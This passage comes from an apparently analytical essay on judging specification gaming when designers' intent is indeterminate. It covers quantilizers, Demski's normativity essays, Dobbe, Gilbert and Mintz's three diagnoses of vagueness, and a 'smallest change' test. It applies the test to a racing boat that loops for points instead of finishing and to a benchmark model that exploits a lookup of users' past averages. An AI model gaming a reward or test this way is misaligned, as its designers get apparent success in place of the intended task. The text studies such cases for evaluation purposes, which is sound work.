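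Finally, people can be surer of a constraint than of any reward that satisfies it. The boat's designers may have no idea what a place is worth but be certain that, for a given place, a faster finish is better. Every reward that values a place at 3 to 12 seconds satisfies that constraint, and the opposite of each violates it. This one constraint therefore excludes the opposite rewards, whose presence in the set prevented any verdict. It is still a normative assumption that nobody could derive from watching the laps, but it would be strange to reject it, and the evaluator can state it without knowing where the set ends.

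### Doing without a final utility function

Some writers on alignment accept that the indeterminacy moves and try to make use of this. Abram Demski's online essay *Learning Normativity* starts from the way people learn a language. Speakers make mistakes, teachers are sometimes wrong, and no list of rules covers every case, yet nearly everyone learns to speak correctly. Demski thinks AI systems should learn how to behave in a similar way, without treating any one source of feedback as final.

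*Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* describes a sequence of attempts to specify what people want. Designers can write a value function directly, but anything they write is likely to go wrong when a system optimises it. They can have the system learn human values, but then they have to specify how it should learn, and they run into Armstrong's results about planners and rewards. They can have it learn how to learn, but that requires another specification. Demski argues that each step gains something but leaves a new problem of the same sort, which the essay describes as facing "the same problem one level up".

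Demski proposes letting the system learn at every level at once and share what it learns between levels. The proposal uses quantilizers, which optimise only mildly. A quantilizer takes options from a distribution that people consider safe, ranks them by a value function, and picks at random from the top few percent. In the proposal, further quantilizers choose the value function, the safe distribution and the percentage, so every part of the specification can be corrected.

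In the follow-up essay, Demski acknowledges that people can give explicit feedback at only so many levels, much as Fine found that intuitions run out after two or three. Guidance at higher levels has to come from what the system has learned at lower ones. Demski rejects any final, perfect statement of what is correct, but still assumes that there are right and wrong ways to use a language. This assumption suits unknown intent better than indeterminate intent, because a system could learn at every level and still find no correct value for a place in a race. But Demski also describes norms as the result of negotiation between people, so the answer in such a case might be whatever the designers eventually agree on.

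Learning at every level also wouldn't produce a single utility function for the incommensurable values that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes.

### Three diagnoses

Whether moving the indeterminacy is a problem depends on why it exists. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) compares three explanations of vagueness in disputes about whether AI systems are safe. Epistemicists believe that a sharp boundary exists but people don't know where it is. Semantic indeterminists believe that a concept is only as definite as a community's agreement about how to use it. Ontic incomparabilists believe that there is no objective basis for preferring one definition to another, a view the paper connects with the claim that human values are incommensurable.

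Applied to a designer's intent, the three explanations give the same set of rewards quite different meanings:

| Source of the doubt | What the members of the set are | What a weight could mean |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden fact | Candidates, one of which is right | The probability of being right |
| Unsettled language | Uses of the designers' words that their community allows | The share of people who use the words that way, or how well a reading fits past use |
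| Incomparable values | Ways of trading the values off, none better supported than the others | Nothing until someone decides how much each should count |

If there is a hidden fact, the edge of the set reflects ignorance, and evidence should help. Evidence may never fully settle where the edge belongs, though. Williamson, the best-known epistemicist, thinks that some boundaries depend on so many details of how people speak that nobody could know them. If the language is unsettled, the designers can settle it by agreeing on a convention. If the values are incomparable, neither evidence nor agreement about words would help, and people have to choose. The critic's objection is most serious here, because whoever chooses the set is making the disputed trade-off. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) argues that even one person's judgements may come from several values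 that hard trade-offs bring into irreducible conflict.

Dobbe and colleagues link each view to a form of feedback. Researchers who look for a hidden fact try to learn people's preferences, those who think the language is unsettled try to produce equitable outcomes, and those who think the values are incomparable defend people's right to refuse a system altogether. The second link seems loose, since a community can agree on a word and still use it unfairly. But they sensibly advise developers to find out which kind of doubt they have before choosing a method, and to give the people affected a way to object.

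The diagnosis is easy to get wrong. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2020) illustrate semantic indeterminacy with Mark Zuckerberg's guess that a mathematical law governs whom and what people care about. The 2021 version uses the same quotation to illustrate epistemicism, which it fits much better.

The 2020 paper also describes a real dispute about intended use. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's face-recognition tool, Rekognition, to compare members of Congress with a database of arrest photos, and reported false matches. Of the members it wrongly matched, 40 percent were people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set a lower confidence threshold than the company recommended for such a sensitive task. Documents can show what Amazon recommended, but not how many false matches a police tool may produce before it is unsafe,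 because the dispute was partly about whom the tool should protect. A set of acceptable error rates would help only if both sides had a say in it.

The 2020 paper's preferred view, based on Chang's idea of parity, is that people who face a hard choice can create new reasons by committing to one option. If so, designers create a new reason when they decide that the course markers matter, so the decision can count only against later boats.

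### The smallest change that reverses a verdict

An evaluator can often examine only the part of a set's boundary that a verdict depends on, instead of defending the whole boundary. The evaluator looks for the smallest change to the set that would reverse the verdict, describes that change in words, and asks whether anyone could have defended it before seeing the behaviour. If so, the verdict depends on a choice that the designers never made; otherwise, the exact boundary doesn't matter to the verdict.

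Take the endless loop, which did worse than an ordinary lap under all three of the designers' readings. The gap was smallest under C, which values finishing but gives some credit for targets: the lap scored 0.5 and the loop 0.2. Under the written reward, points, the lap scored 0.4 and the loop 1.0. Now mix C with points, giving points a share $t$ of the weight. The loop catches up with the lap when

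$$0.3\,(1-t)=0.6\,t,$$

which gives $t=1/3$. Mixing points with A or B instead would take a share of at least one half. To overturn the verdict in this way, somebody therefore has to admit a reward that adds a large extra allowance for points to the credit C already gives for targets. Under that reward, a boat that never finishes is as good as one that completes the course. The researchers had described the goal as finishing, so this would have been very hard to defend before the race, and the accusation stands wherever the exact edge of the set lies.

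The share of one third depends on how the evaluator scaled the rewards, and another measure of distance might pick out a different change. Therefore, no fixed number can separate safe verdicts from fragile ones, and the description of the change matters more than its size. "Defensible" also has borderline cases, so the test doesn't end the regress, but it replaces a question about every possible reward with a question about one or two, which people can often answer.

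The lookup of users' past averages in *BAITBENCH* is harder to judge. Suppose that, compared with an honest model, the lookup lowers the prediction error by 6 points for existing customers and raises it by 2 points for new ones. If a fraction $q$ of future customers are existing ones, the average improvement is

$$6q-2(1-q)=8q-2,$$

so the lookup does worse than the honest model whenever $q$ is below 25 percent. If the admissible set covers values of $q$ from 0 to 20 percent, the lookup counts as gaming. Raising the upper limit to 30 percent makes the case undecided.

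Whether that change is defensible depends on what the designers had recorded. If the company had planned to use the model only in a country where it had no customers yet, nobody could defend 30 percent. If nobody had considered who the customers would be, 30 percent is as reasonable as 20, and the evaluator should report that the case is undecided. The *BAITBENCH* instructions left $q$ open in half the runs. In the other half, their warning about overlapping users effectively set $q$ to zero, so defending the lookup in those runs would contradict the instructions.
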